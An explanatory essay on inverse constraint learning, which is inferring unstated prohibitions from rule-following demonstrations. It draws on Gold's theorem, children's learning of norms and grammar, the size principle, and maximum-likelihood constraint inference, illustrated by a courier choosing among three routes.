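# Inferring unstated behavioral constraints from demonstrations that never show a violation

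## Constraints, norms and demonstrations

Inverse constraint learning is the task of inferring what rules forbid by watching someone who follows them. Robotics researchers study it because they would like machines to learn safety limits from a competent driver or operator, rather than from a list that someone has to write. People face a version of this task whenever they enter an unfamiliar place. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, describe a visitor to a cafeteria in a foreign country. A handful of people are eating there, and there is no sign about trays. One diner stands up and carries a tray to a rack at the far end of the room.

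The visitor can explain that walk in at least three ways. There may be a rule that diners return their trays, in which case it binds the visitor too. The diner may simply like to leave a clean table, a preference that binds nobody else. Or returning trays may be a habit, something most people here do although nobody would mind if they stopped. Watching more diners helps rule out the second explanation, since ten strangers are unlikely to share that preference. It helps much less with the third, because a rule and a habit can produce the same behavior. Tan and Ong leave habits out of their work, reasoning that an observer can learn a mere regularity just by watching. In their story, the visitor can tell there is a rule when a second diner leaves a tray behind and a third loudly scolds the second. Without those two diners, the visitor has only one-sided evidence, meaning examples of allowed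 behavior and no example that anyone has marked as wrong.

### A task with a forbidden set

Engineers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, a model with four main parts. The states are the situations that can arise, such as the position and speed of a car. The actions are what the agent can do in each state. The transitions, also called the dynamics, give the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. The reward is a number attached to each state and action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 usually makes later rewards count for less.

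A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone who performs the task competently and follows the rules. The demonstrator's competence lets the learner treat a detour as deliberate rather than a mistake, and their obedience guarantees that everything in the recording is permitted.

A constraint is a limit on which states or actions are allowed, regardless of the reward for breaking it. The states or actions it rules out form the forbidden set. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) give the example of a generic driving model that includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road might have a speed limit of 100 km/h and a maximum engine acceleration of 4 m/s². The forbidden set then contains every state-action pair that exceeds either limit, and adding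 the constraint to the model removes those actions from the ones available to the agent.

The formalism represents a legal limit and a mechanical one in the same way, and both can produce the same demonstrations. A car that never exceeds 100 km/h looks the same whether the law or the engine keeps it from going faster. The formalism can also represent obligations if they are reworded as prohibitions. For example, "Return your tray" becomes a ban on leaving while the tray is still on the table.

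### A limit and a price

A penalty in the reward, however large, can be outweighed by a large enough gain, so it is not equivalent to a hard constraint. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that must not hit pedestrians, a requirement they consider more natural to state as a hard constraint. Suppose the designer instead subtracts a penalty F from the reward for every collision, and a short cut adds g to the reward by saving time but carries a probability p of hitting someone. A car that maximizes expected reward takes the short cut whenever g is greater than p times F. Raising F shrinks the range of risks the car will take, but under any finite penalty it will still take some. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of training environments released with an essay on safe exploration, makes the same point with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays for each collision, for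 which reckless driving is the better policy if the trips pay well enough.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) defines a hard constraint as a function c of the state and action that must stay at or below zero at every step with probability 1. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) that doesn't meet this condition is ruled out, however much reward it would earn.

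Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trace the difference to an axiom of expected utility theory. Under this theory, anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms acts as if maximizing the average of a single number. One of the axioms, continuity, requires that if a fast safe trip is better than a slow safe trip, and the slow trip is better than killing a pedestrian, then some gamble between the fast trip and the death is exactly as good as the slow trip. For someone who regards the death as infinitely bad, no such gamble exists, because any chance of death makes the gamble worse than the slow trip, and with no chance of death it is better. No single reward number can represent these preferences. They require a score with two entries, in which safety is compared first and everything else only breaks ties.

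Still, in a deterministic environment, a large enough penalty does keep an optimal agent out of the forbidden set, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives how large it must be. Suppose that ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, that an agent which enters an unsafe state stays there and receives a reward of −C at every step from then on, and that a fatal mistake leads to such a state within H steps. The agent will avoid the mistake if C is greater than 1/γ^H − 1, where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, a penalty of about 1.9 is enough if the unsafe state is ten steps away, but it takes about 193 if the state is fifty steps away. The penalty needed therefore depends on the rewards, the discounting and the number of steps between the mistake and the unsafe state. *ROSARL* (2023), which looks for the smallest penalty that produces safe behavior, likewise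 finds that it varies with the environment's dynamics. A designer who knows all this can choose a penalty that works, but the same penalty may not work in a new task.

The difference between a constraint and a penalty matters for a learner because the two can lead to different behavior in a new setting. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The best route to a goal passes through a certain place and earns 10, while the second-best route avoids the place and earns 9. The demonstrator always takes the second. A learner might conclude that the place is forbidden, or that passing through it carries a penalty of 1.5, which would reduce the first route's value to 8.5. Both conclusions fit the demonstrations. Suppose that in a new setting the first route still earns 10 but the second earns only 8. A learner that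 inferred the constraint still avoids the place, but one that inferred the penalty compares 8.5 with 8 and goes through it.

Penalties have a further problem, even when the designer is free to tune them. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, construct a one-variable problem in which no fixed penalty gives the right answer. The task is to minimize cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x no higher than some limit. The best permitted point lies exactly at the limit. But if the designer minimizes cos x + c sin x instead, the solution is x = π/2 for every c below 1, which breaks the limit, and x = 0 for every c above 1, which keeps sin x lower than the limit requires. They do not advocate constraints everywhere, and they grant that penalties may work better for a soft preference or for one goal among several.

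Almost every real car trip carries some risk to pedestrians, so a hard constraint that requires zero probability of harm might rule out driving altogether. The two-entry score of Shakerinava and colleagues avoids this problem by ranking the safest available policy first, even when no policy is perfectly safe. Many engineers instead use soft constraints, which cap the average cost and allow an occasional episode above the cap. OpenAI's remedy for the reckless car does this by setting an acceptable collision rate and adjusting the penalty until the car meets it. Hard constraints are simpler for thinking about prohibitions, so "constraint" on its own will mean a hard constraint.

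### The inverse problem

In the ordinary, forward problem, the designer supplies the reward, the dynamics and the constraint, and an algorithm computes what to do. The inverse problem runs the other way. The learner receives:

- the states, the actions and the dynamics;
- the nominal reward, meaning the reward that the demonstrator is assumed to pursue before any unknown constraint comes in;
- a set of demonstrations, each of which does well by that reward while staying out of the forbidden set.

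*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver who crosses a forest without touching a tree. The learner knows the driver's destination and sees the path, and it tries to infer the constraint, which is where the trees are.

Inverse constraint learning takes the reward as given and infers the constraints on pursuing it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which is older and better known, uses similar demonstrations to infer the reward itself.

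Published versions of the problem differ in their details. Zhang and colleagues do not assume that the learner knows the dynamics, and instead fit a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, also start from safe demonstrations, visible rewards and unknown constraints, but they aim to learn a good policy rather than identify the forbidden set. Many authors, including Liu and colleagues, call the field inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

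The most important assumption is that the reward is known. Liu and colleagues explain that many combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same behavior, so researchers fix the reward to have some hope of finding the constraint. In the cafeteria, this means telling the visitor in advance that diners dislike walking. The visitor then has to explain why they walk to the rack anyway. Without that information, a taste for tidy tables would explain the trip just as well as a rule.

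Scobee and Sastry suggest two sources for the nominal reward. It can be generic, such as reaching the goal quickly or using little energy. Or it can be learned from behavior recorded when the constraint was absent. They first recorded people walking through an empty space, learned a reward from those walks, and then used it to detect an obstacle from the way people walked later. The second method is more convincing, but for most rules of interest nobody has recordings from before the rule applied, and they can be hard to get, as with drivers who have never heard of traffic law.

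### The child's version

Young children have to learn norms, shared standards of what one ought or ought not to do in a context. *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms* calls this a key developmental task, since a child needs to learn a group's norms to become an accepted member of it. Much of the evidence children get comes from watching adults follow norms, such as putting shoes by the door or waiting for others before eating. Adults rarely break a rule just to show what it forbids. By the age of three, children who have seen an adult use a new object in one way will protest when a puppet uses it in another. It is disputed whether this shows any grasp of a norm, and *Rethinking Norm Psychology* suggests that the children may only be reacting to something they didn't expect.

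For both children and machines, a record of permitted acts alone is not enough to tell which of the missing acts are forbidden. Both need extra assumptions. Researchers must write these down for a machine, which makes them easy to inspect. A child's assumptions are unwritten, but experimenters can vary what the child sees and hears to find out what makes a difference. Tan and Ong link the two literatures by proposing that people think of norms as constraints shared by everyone in a setting, in contrast to desires, which belong to individuals.

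But the two tasks differ, mostly in ways that make the child's easier. Hers is harder in one respect, because she isn't given the nominal reward and has to guess what people want at the same time as she guesses what they may not do.

But the child sees many people. If a norm is shared while tastes vary, each new person who behaves the same way makes a private taste a less likely explanation. Engineers get similar evidence when they collect demonstrations of several tasks under one constraint, as in the setup that Qadri and colleagues use. Their learner knows from the outset that the constraint is common to all the tasks, whereas the child has to find out which people share which constraints.

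A child also hears language. English can express norms with "should" and "must", but also less directly. *How Spanish speakers express norms using generic person markers* cites sentences such as "Boys don't cry", which are phrased as descriptions but work as instructions. Small differences in wording seem to matter to young children. In *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021) had 104 children aged about three and a half help set up a tea party. Each child first chose an item and then heard somebody endorse a less appealing one. Half of the endorsements were worded like "For tea parties at Duke, we always use this kind of snack", and half like "For my tea party today, I feel like using this snack". Out of two chances with each wording, children gave up their own choice 0.56 times on average for the first and 0.37 times for the second. The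 effect is modest, and most children kept their own choice either way. Still, the first wording contains no "should", and a silent recording of the same person picking the same snack could not have conveyed the difference between the two.

Finally, people correct toddlers. Dahl (2016), in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, filmed 26 American families at home when the children were about 14, 19 and 24 months old. Over 72 visits, he counted 1,861 occasions (10.3 an hour) on which a mother tried to stop something the child was doing or told the child it was wrong. The mother gave a reason in 41 percent of them. More than half concerned mess and inconvenience, and only 6.4 percent concerned harm to others. The families were mostly well educated and came from one metropolitan area, so the exact rate may not hold elsewhere. Even a much lower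 rate would give a toddler examples of her own violations and of people's responses to them, which inverse constraint learning, by definition, does not give the machine.

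## What evidence without violations leaves open

Demonstrations without violations can leave many possible constraints open. For example, if a floor is divided into a three-by-three grid and any cell may be forbidden, there are 2^9 = 512 possible forbidden sets, including the empty one. Someone who knows and follows the rules walks up the left-hand column and then along the top row, passing through five cells. Those five must be allowed, but each of the other four could be allowed or forbidden, which leaves 2^4 = 16 possible forbidden sets. In general, if there are G cells and the path goes through T different ones, 2^(G−T) sets remain.

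One of the 16 remaining sets forbids nothing, and another forbids all four cells that the walker missed. Each of those four cells is forbidden in eight of the sets and allowed in the other eight. A learner who began by treating all 512 sets as equally likely gave each cell an even chance of being forbidden. The walk cuts the number of possible sets by a factor of 32 but leaves that chance unchanged for the unvisited cells.

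More demonstrations can show that more cells are allowed, but they can never rule out the possibility that nothing is forbidden, because every safe path is consistent with it. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted the possible forbidden sets for a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. There were 2^25, or about 33.6 million, before any demonstrations, 262,144 after one, 4,096 after two, 1,024 after three and 256 after four. The four paths covered 17 of the 25 cells, and each of the other eight could still be either allowed or forbidden. Chou and colleagues narrowed the 256 sets to 3 only by also using what they knew about the demonstrators' goals.

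A learner can also infer more by starting with fewer possible rules. Suppose it assumes that either nothing on the nine-cell floor is forbidden or exactly one full row or column is. Its hypothesis space, the set of constraints it can consider, then has seven members instead of 512. The walk touched every row and column, which rules out six of the seven, so the learner concludes that nothing is forbidden. That conclusion depends on the assumption as much as on the walk. If the real rule forbids only the center cell, the learner will still be certain that nothing is forbidden.

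### Gold's theorem

A theorem E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 shows that, for some hypothesis spaces, even unlimited evidence without violations is not enough to identify the rule. Gold studied how anyone could learn a language from examples of its sentences, and treated a language as a set of strings over a fixed alphabet. The problem is the same if the strings stand for acts and the language is the set of acts a rule allows.

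In Gold's setting, the learner knows a class of candidate languages, one of which is the true one. It receives sentences of the true language one at a time. The sequence, which Gold called a text, can be in any order and repeat sentences any number of times, but it must include every sentence of the language at least once. After each sentence the learner guesses a language, and it succeeds if from some point on its guesses are always right. It doesn't have to know that it has reached that point. A class is "identifiable in the limit" if a single learner succeeds on every text for every language in the class.

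Gold's theorem states that no class containing all the finite languages and at least one infinite language is identifiable in the limit from text. Gold proved this even when the text must be one that a computer program could generate. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a version that isolates the cause of the failure. A class is not identifiable if it contains an infinite chain of languages, each a proper subset of the next, along with the language made up of all the sentences in the chain.

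Suppose a shop may limit how many packets of sugar a customer can buy. The limit could be any whole number, or there could be no limit. These possibilities form a chain, because each higher limit allows every purchase that a lower one does. An observer sees purchases but never a refusal. A cautious observer might guess that the limit equals the largest purchase so far. If there is a limit, somebody eventually buys that many, and the guess is right from then on. If there is no limit, the observer keeps raising the guess forever.

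So an observer who can also succeed in the unlimited shop must switch to "no limit" after seeing finitely many purchases. Suppose the largest was 12 packets. A shop with a limit of 12 could have produced the same purchases and could go on selling 12 packets or fewer indefinitely. If the observer sticks with "no limit", it is wrong about that shop. If it eventually goes back to 12, somebody can then buy 13, and purchases of up to 13 can continue until the observer changes its guess again. Repeating this produces a record in which purchases grow without bound and the guess never settles. That record comes from a shop with no limit, so the observer fails there instead.

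Refusals would solve the problem. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) summarizes Gold's own remedy, in which the learner keeps guessing the infinite language until it sees a negative example. In the shop, the observer guesses "no limit" until the shop refuses a sale. Once the shop has refused to sell a customer 20 packets, only limits below 20 remain possible, and the cautious strategy works.

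Johnson lists several well-known authors who have misread the theorem, for example as a claim about complexity. The difficulty comes from how the candidate rules overlap. If there is only one candidate, the learner already has the rule, however complicated it is. An infinite class of rules is easy to learn if no two of them allow the same act, because one example identifies the rule.

In 1980, Dana Angluin showed exactly when overlapping languages can be learned from positive examples alone. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) restates her condition that every language L in the class must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its sentences such that no language in the class contains all of them and is also a proper subset of L. A learner that has seen the tell-tale can guess L and rule out any narrower language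 in the class. The rule "at most 12 packets" has the tell-tale 12, since any limit that allows 12 also allows everything below it. "No limit" has no tell-tale, because any finite list of purchases has a largest number m, and "at most m" covers the list and is narrower. If everyone knows that the shop never stocks more than 50, "no limit" means the same as "at most 50", and the class becomes learnable.

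The condition is sometimes easier to meet than it looks. The collection whose i-th language consists of all multiples of i meets it, though Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly say it does not. The number i is a tell-tale for the i-th language, because any language in the collection that contains i also contains every multiple of i. A learner that guesses the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far will eventually be right.

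The nine-cell floor also passes, since every candidate is finite. A learner that treats every unvisited cell as forbidden will end up with the correct forbidden set if people eventually enter every allowed cell. Gold's definition of a text guarantees this, but real demonstrations don't. People crossing a room to reach the door have no reason to visit the corners, so the learner will keep treating the corners as forbidden.

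Karbasi and colleagues explain that positive examples will eventually contradict a candidate language that omits part of the true language, but will never contradict one that contains all of the true language and more. Likewise, safe behavior can expose a candidate rule that is too strict, but not one whose only fault is being too lax.

"(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models" proves that a checker shown only true statements faces a problem exactly as hard as identifying a language from examples when it must decide whether a model ever produces a false statement. This is impossible for most collections of languages. If the checker also receives statements labeled as false, it can succeed for every countable collection by testing whether the model produces any of them. Deciding whether an agent ever breaks an unstated rule has the same form, with permitted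 behavior in place of true statements and violations in place of false ones.

Following a rule can be easier than identifying it. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan showed in 2024 (cited by Karbasi and colleagues) that, given only positive examples from a language in any countable collection of infinite languages, a learner can eventually produce only new, correct sentences in that language. A learner might therefore come to follow a rule that it never identifies. However, the result doesn't limit how many mistakes the learner makes first, and later work found that producing the full range of the language's sentences is harder.

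*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026) describes recent versions of the learning problem in which the learner may answer with a short list of candidates or sees the steps by which a machine accepted each sentence. With those steps, the learner can identify grammars at every standard level of complexity.

### The dispute over children's grammar

Gold's theorem became well known because of an argument about how children learn to talk. In Johnson's example, a child picks up all of English plus sentences such as "Kicked Mary the boy". Nothing she hears will conflict with this larger language, since every English sentence belongs to it. Yet children don't end up speaking it. Linguists call this the logical problem of language acquisition, and much of the dispute is over whether children get "negative evidence", meaning information that some string of words is not a sentence.

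One camp, associated with Noam Chomsky, holds that children get too little evidence about which sentences are ungrammatical and must therefore be born with knowledge that narrows the possibilities. Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, examined the suggestion that parents give noisy feedback by responding in certain ways more often after an error. He calculated that a child would have to repeat a sentence word for word at least 85 times to decide with reasonable certainty that it was ungrammatical. He also found no type of feedback that reached all children, at all ages, for all kinds of error. Since children eventually stop saying things like "goed", Marcus concluded that they must have some internal means of unlearning mistakes.

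Even explicit correction can fail. MacWhinney (2004), in *A multiple process solution to the logical problem of language acquisition*, retells an exchange recorded in the 1960s. A child says "Nobody don't like me", and the mother supplies the right version. This happens eight times. When she asks the child to listen carefully, the child says "Nobody don't likes me". *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (2003), however, argues that children do recognize a correction when a parent rephrases what they said.

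Other critics think children can manage without corrections by noticing what adults never say, which is usually called indirect negative evidence. The philosopher Jesse Prinz proposed that children predict the words they are about to hear and treat a failed prediction as a sign that their rule is wrong. Johnson accepts that such evidence could solve the logical problem, because a child who never hears anything like "Kicked Mary the boy" can retreat to a smaller language. But Gold's theorem still applies, because it covers every possible learner, including one that makes predictions.

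But Johnson also thinks the theorem has little bearing on children. Gold's learner has to succeed on every text, however strange or repetitive, and has no deadline. Children only have to learn from normal surroundings, and they do it within a few years, after about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate. He compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which doesn't trouble people who make calculators. He seems right about the theorem, and his point removes one argument for innate grammar, but we still need to explain why children don't learn to say "Kicked Mary the boy."

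MacWhinney explains children's language learning by several ordinary processes working together, among them caution about using forms they haven't heard, learning word by word, and competition between rival forms. He also argues that his opponents underestimate what children hear. Chomsky had pointed out that children form questions like "Is the man who is running coming?" without ever moving the wrong "is" to the front, although they might never have heard such a question. MacWhinney searched a large database of conversations with children and found only one question of this type in about three million utterances, but hundreds of related ones, such as "Which is the dog that is clawing at the door?", from which a child could learn the pattern.

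Those counts make it hard to rely on absence alone. The correct form turned up once in three million utterances, while a form that no adult would use would presumably turn up zero times. A child who treated unheard forms as forbidden would have very little evidence to tell the two apart, and would rule out a good deal of normal English. The result also depends on what counts as the same form. The linguist Kimball reported in 1973 that a million sentences contained no example like "It may have been raining". MacWhinney's search found five cases of "may have been", but 136 of the same construction with "might", "could", "should" or "would". A learner that tracks individual words would therefore find a gap, even though there are plenty of examples of the general pattern.

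The dispute applies better to machines than to children learning norms, because adults, like the mothers Dahl filmed, correct children's conduct far more readily than their grammar.

### When absence counts as evidence

Gold found one exception to his negative result. Suppose the learner can assume that a sufficiently simple kind of program (a "primitive recursive" one) generates the text, and may answer by naming a program that lists the language. It can then identify any language that a computer can list. It does this by looking for a program that reproduces the whole sequence so far, so the order of the sentences becomes informative. Johnson sees no interesting psychological reading of this exception, but it shows that knowing how the examples are generated can make up for the lack of negative ones.

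Psychologists studying generalization make a more modest assumption of this kind, about how examples are sampled. In strong sampling, the examples come from the set of things the rule allows. In weak sampling, they arise independently of the rule, and the learner finds out only that each one is allowed. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling assumptions in inductive generalization*, describe the two as extremes and argue that people have to assume something about sampling before they can generalize.

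Strong sampling leads to the size principle, a central part of the Bayesian account in Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*. If a candidate rule h allows |h| equally likely options and the observations are independent, the probability of seeing n particular allowed options is (1/|h|)^n. A rule that allows fewer options gives each one a higher probability, so every observation that fits both a narrower and a wider rule favors the narrower one.

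Suppose a cafeteria serves eight dishes, and the rule for staff is either wide (they may take any dish) or narrow (they may take only a certain four). An observer sees three people choose, and each takes a dish from those four. If people choose at random among the dishes they are allowed, the probability of those choices is (1/4)^3, or 1 in 64, under the narrow rule and (1/8)^3, or 1 in 512, under the wide rule. The observations favor the narrow rule by 8 to 1, and every further choice from the same four doubles the ratio. After ten choices it is 1,024 to 1. An observer who initially considered the wide rule eight times as likely would be undecided after three choices.

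Under weak sampling, the demonstrated choices have the same probability whichever rule is in force. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the choices aren't evidence for either rule, however many there are.

The same assumption makes a considerable difference on the nine-cell floor. If the five visited cells came from five independent draws from the allowed cells, rather than from a walk, and all 512 forbidden sets were equally likely at the start, each unvisited cell would be forbidden with probability 69 percent instead of 50. The probability that all four are forbidden rises to 24 percent, and the probability that no cell is forbidden drops to 1.3 percent. If 20 draws land only in those five cells, each of the other four is forbidden with probability 97 percent. Such draws can never rule out that every cell is allowed, but they make it unlikely.

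Scobee and Sastry's maximum likelihood method for inferring constraints uses a similar calculation, but it sums over possible paths, weighted by reward, instead of just counting options.

The size principle can favor rules that are too narrow when there are few observations. After a single example, the rule with the highest likelihood is the one that allows only that example. To avoid adopting it, the learner needs either a hypothesis space that excludes such rules or a prior that gives them low probability.

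People seem to follow the size principle only some of the time. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that participants followed it more often when he made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but even then they didn't follow it consistently. Navarro and colleagues found that some participants behaved as if sampling was strong and others as if it was weak, and that changing the story about where the examples came from made no difference.

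### Examples that are missing for other reasons

Strong sampling is an assumption about where the examples come from, and it can easily be false, for instance when someone edits the collection. Suppose that all eight dishes are available and the diners ignore the rule, but the manager publishes photographs only of trays that comply with it. Every photograph shows one of the four permitted dishes, each equally often. The size principle still favors the narrow rule, which is indeed the rule the manager used to pick the photographs. But the observer would be wrong to conclude that the diners follow it. The published photographs would look the same whether all the trays complied or only half did.

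If the manager also discloses how many photographs are missing, even one withheld because the tray broke the rule proves that something is forbidden, although the observer never sees what was on that tray. This is about the smallest amount of negative evidence anyone could have, but it rules out the hypothesis that nothing is forbidden, which is the only one that no number of compliant trays could eliminate.

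Editing can also remove actions that are allowed. A delivery company might delete the recording of any trip on which the driver broke the speed limit. If drivers speed mostly on motorways, most motorway trips disappear, along with the lawful driving in them. A learner that treats the remaining trips as a fair sample of what is permitted may well conclude that drivers are supposed to stay off motorways.

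The speech children hear is also edited, in a sense. MacWhinney cites a study which found that mothers speak to their children almost entirely in well-formed sentences. The absence of "Kicked Mary the boy" from that speech is a fair clue to English grammar. But mothers also leave out swearing and most talk about mortgages, both of which are grammatical.

A demonstrator may also have had no occasion to break the rule. In the cafeteria, perhaps the other four dishes weren't on the counter. Let q be the proportion of observations in which all eight dishes were available, and suppose that in the rest only the four that the narrow rule permits were available. Each of those four still has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule, but q/8 + (1−q)/4 under the wide rule. Each observation then favors the narrow rule by a factor of 1/(1−q/2), which is 2 when q is 1 and shrinks to 1 as q falls to 0.

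| Share of observations with all eight dishes available | Odds for the narrow rule after three observations |
|---|---|
| All | 8 to 1 |
| Half | 2.4 to 1 |
| One in ten | 1.2 to 1 |
| None | 1 to 1 |

If the observer knows which days had the full menu, it can ignore the other days and count each full-menu choice as a doubling. Similarly, a thousand hours of driving recorded in traffic jams, with no speed above 30 km/h, don't help determine whether the limit is 80 or 100.

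An option's absence from the demonstrations suggests a constraint only if the option was available and the demonstrator had some reason to want it. Someone who dislikes fish will leave it on the counter every day, whether or not a rule forbids it. An observer can account for unavailable dishes with a list of what was on offer, but accounting for the diner's tastes requires knowing what the diner would have chosen if everything were allowed.

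## Inferring a prohibition from a reward passed up

Inverse constraint learning starts from the nominal reward, which describes what the demonstrator wants. The learner can use it to compute what she would do if nothing were forbidden, then compare that with what she did to find where they differ.

Suppose a bicycle courier carries parcels from a depot to a shop. There are three routes, with lengths of 2, 3 and 4 kilometers, and the shortest goes through a park. The courier wants to ride as little as possible, but she takes the 3-kilometer route every time. An observer might reason as follows:

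1. The courier wants a short ride.
2. The park route was available, and it is shorter than the one she took.
3. She knew about the park route and was able to ride it.
4. She didn't take it.
5. So something forbade it.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use the same idea in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. They take the actions that would maximize the reward, remove the ones the expert took, and treat the rest as probably forbidden.

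The conclusion follows only if the courier also acts on what she wants and knows, rather than out of carelessness or routine. Zhang and colleagues prove a version without this gap by assuming that the demonstration is the best permitted course of action. Any course that would have earned more must then break the constraint at some step, since otherwise the demonstration would not be the best one permitted.

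The proof also covers short stretches of a trip. To the reward for each stretch, it adds the most the demonstrator could still earn afterwards without breaking the constraint, so a quick gain doesn't make a stretch look better if it leads to a larger loss later. The proof doesn't identify which step breaks the constraint. For example, bicycles might be allowed in the park but not on the footbridge at its far end.

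The proof is sound, but its assumption that the courier took the best permitted ride is open to doubt. The assumption holds only if the learner is right about the courier's goal and the courier knows her options and chooses well among them. Zhang and colleagues don't expect their assumptions to hold exactly in practice.

### Other reasons for a detour

The courier might have a goal that isn't in the learner's model, such as buying lunch at a bakery on the middle route. A learner that assumes she cares only about distance will infer a ban on the park and become more confident in it with more trips. One way to address this is to learn her reward from rides she made before any ban could have existed, as Scobee and Sastry did with people walking through an empty space.

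Scobee (2020), in *Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls learning both the reward and the constraint from the same demonstrations ill-posed unless the learner makes further assumptions. Zhang and colleagues list the need for a known reward among their method's limitations. Watching couriers with different destinations would help somewhat. If riders bound for a dozen shops all avoid the park, one bakery can't explain it, though a widespread dislike of the park could.

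The courier may also have meant to turn into the park and missed the gate. Chou and colleagues allow for such mistakes by assuming only that a demonstration is at most a known factor worse than the best permitted one. If a courier's trips take at most 10 percent longer than necessary, a 33-minute trip means no permitted route takes less than 30 minutes. A 25-minute shortcut must then break a rule, but a 31-minute one might be allowed. Scobee and Sastry instead treat mistakes as random, with large ones less likely than small ones.

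Neither reply fully addresses errors that are all in the same direction. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2022) had a person steer a one-tenth-scale car around an obstacle marked on a track. They divided the track into 28 regions and inferred from each drive which one was blocked. For three of the seven drives, the result was the region that best matched the obstacle. For the other four, it was the region next to it, because the driver had turned slightly earlier than necessary. The inferred region was still close to the real one, but a method that assumes drivers turn as tightly as they can will include their safety margin in the obstacle.

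The courier might also not know about the path through the park. This is a serious problem for the argument, because her route would leave out the path whether she didn't know about it or wasn't allowed to take it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), for example, studies this problem in the related task of inferring preferences. For constraints, the practical response is to use several demonstrators who know the area.

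Or she may know the path and be unable to use it, perhaps because her cargo bike doesn't fit through the gate. The observer is then right that something stopped her, but it wasn't a rule. For some purposes, a physical limit like this is what the observer wants to find. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, suggest watching people with lower back pain stand up from a chair to infer which joint positions they avoid. Their test used a simulated pendulum of variable length as a simple model of the body. After five demonstrations, the method's two highest-ranked candidate constraints closely matched the real one.

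Finally, the courier may have picked the middle route on her first day and never reconsidered it. Recordings from before the ban would help too, since they would show the same habit. Without them, the observer needs recordings of other couriers, though they may have learned the route from her.

### Putting a probability on each route

Scobee and Sastry replace the all-or-nothing argument with a probabilistic one. Their method borrows a model called maximum entropy, in which people usually choose high-reward options but sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of a trajectory, meaning a complete sequence of states and actions, is

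P = exp(R)/Z

where R is the total reward along the trajectory. Z is the sum of exp(R) over every trajectory the demonstrator could have taken, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. One extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

The full formula has exp(βR) in place of exp(R), where β describes how closely the demonstrator sticks to the goal. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches a perfect optimizer. Scobee and Sastry leave β out because they assume the reward's scale already reflects it. In the model-car experiment, Stocking and colleagues set β to match how the person drove when there was no obstacle to avoid.

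A constraint C removes every trajectory that violates it. The sum then runs only over the remaining trajectories, so it falls from Z to a smaller number, Z(C), and the probability of each permitted trajectory rises from exp(R)/Z to exp(R)/Z(C). The rewards themselves don't change. If the demonstrations are independent, N of them become more probable by a factor of

(Z/Z(C))^N

as long as none of them violates C. If even one does, their joint probability under C is zero.

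Scobee and Sastry start by treating all candidate constraints as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the most probable constraint is then the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. This is the constraint with the smallest Z(C) among those that no demonstration violates.

Let p be the expected proportion of trajectories that violate C under the model without the constraint. Then Z(C)/Z is 1 − p, the expected proportion that comply, and each demonstration contributes a factor of 1/(1 − p). So the best constraint is the one that excludes the largest share of the trajectories predicted by the unconstrained model while allowing every demonstration. If every trajectory has the same reward, the calculation reduces to the size principle.

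To find p for each candidate, the algorithm starts from the demonstrator's expected behavior and works forward in time, tracking the proportion of trajectories that have included each state, action or other feature at least once. It counts a trajectory once even if it crosses the same cell three times, because banning the cell would remove that trajectory only once.

As Stocking and colleagues point out, a learner can rank all the candidates before seeing any demonstrations, then use the demonstrations to cross some of them off. This makes the method fast but fragile. If 99 couriers avoid the park and one rides through it, the method drops the ban on the park entirely. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method needs demonstrations without any violations, and suggest relaxing this requirement in later work.

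### The three routes

Let the courier's reward be minus the length of the route in kilometers. The three routes then have weights exp(−2) = 0.135, exp(−3) = 0.050 and exp(−4) = 0.018, which add up to Z = 0.203. If nothing is forbidden, she should take the short route 67 percent of the time, the middle one 24 percent and the long one 9 percent, but she takes the middle route all five times.

If the short route is forbidden, the sum drops to 0.068. Each trip becomes 2.99 times as probable, and the five together become about 238 times as probable.

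| Forbidden | Sum of weights | Chance of the middle route per trip | Probability of all five trips, relative to no ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.203 | 24% | 1 |
| Long route | 0.185 | 27% | 1.6 |
| Short route | 0.068 | 73% | 238 |
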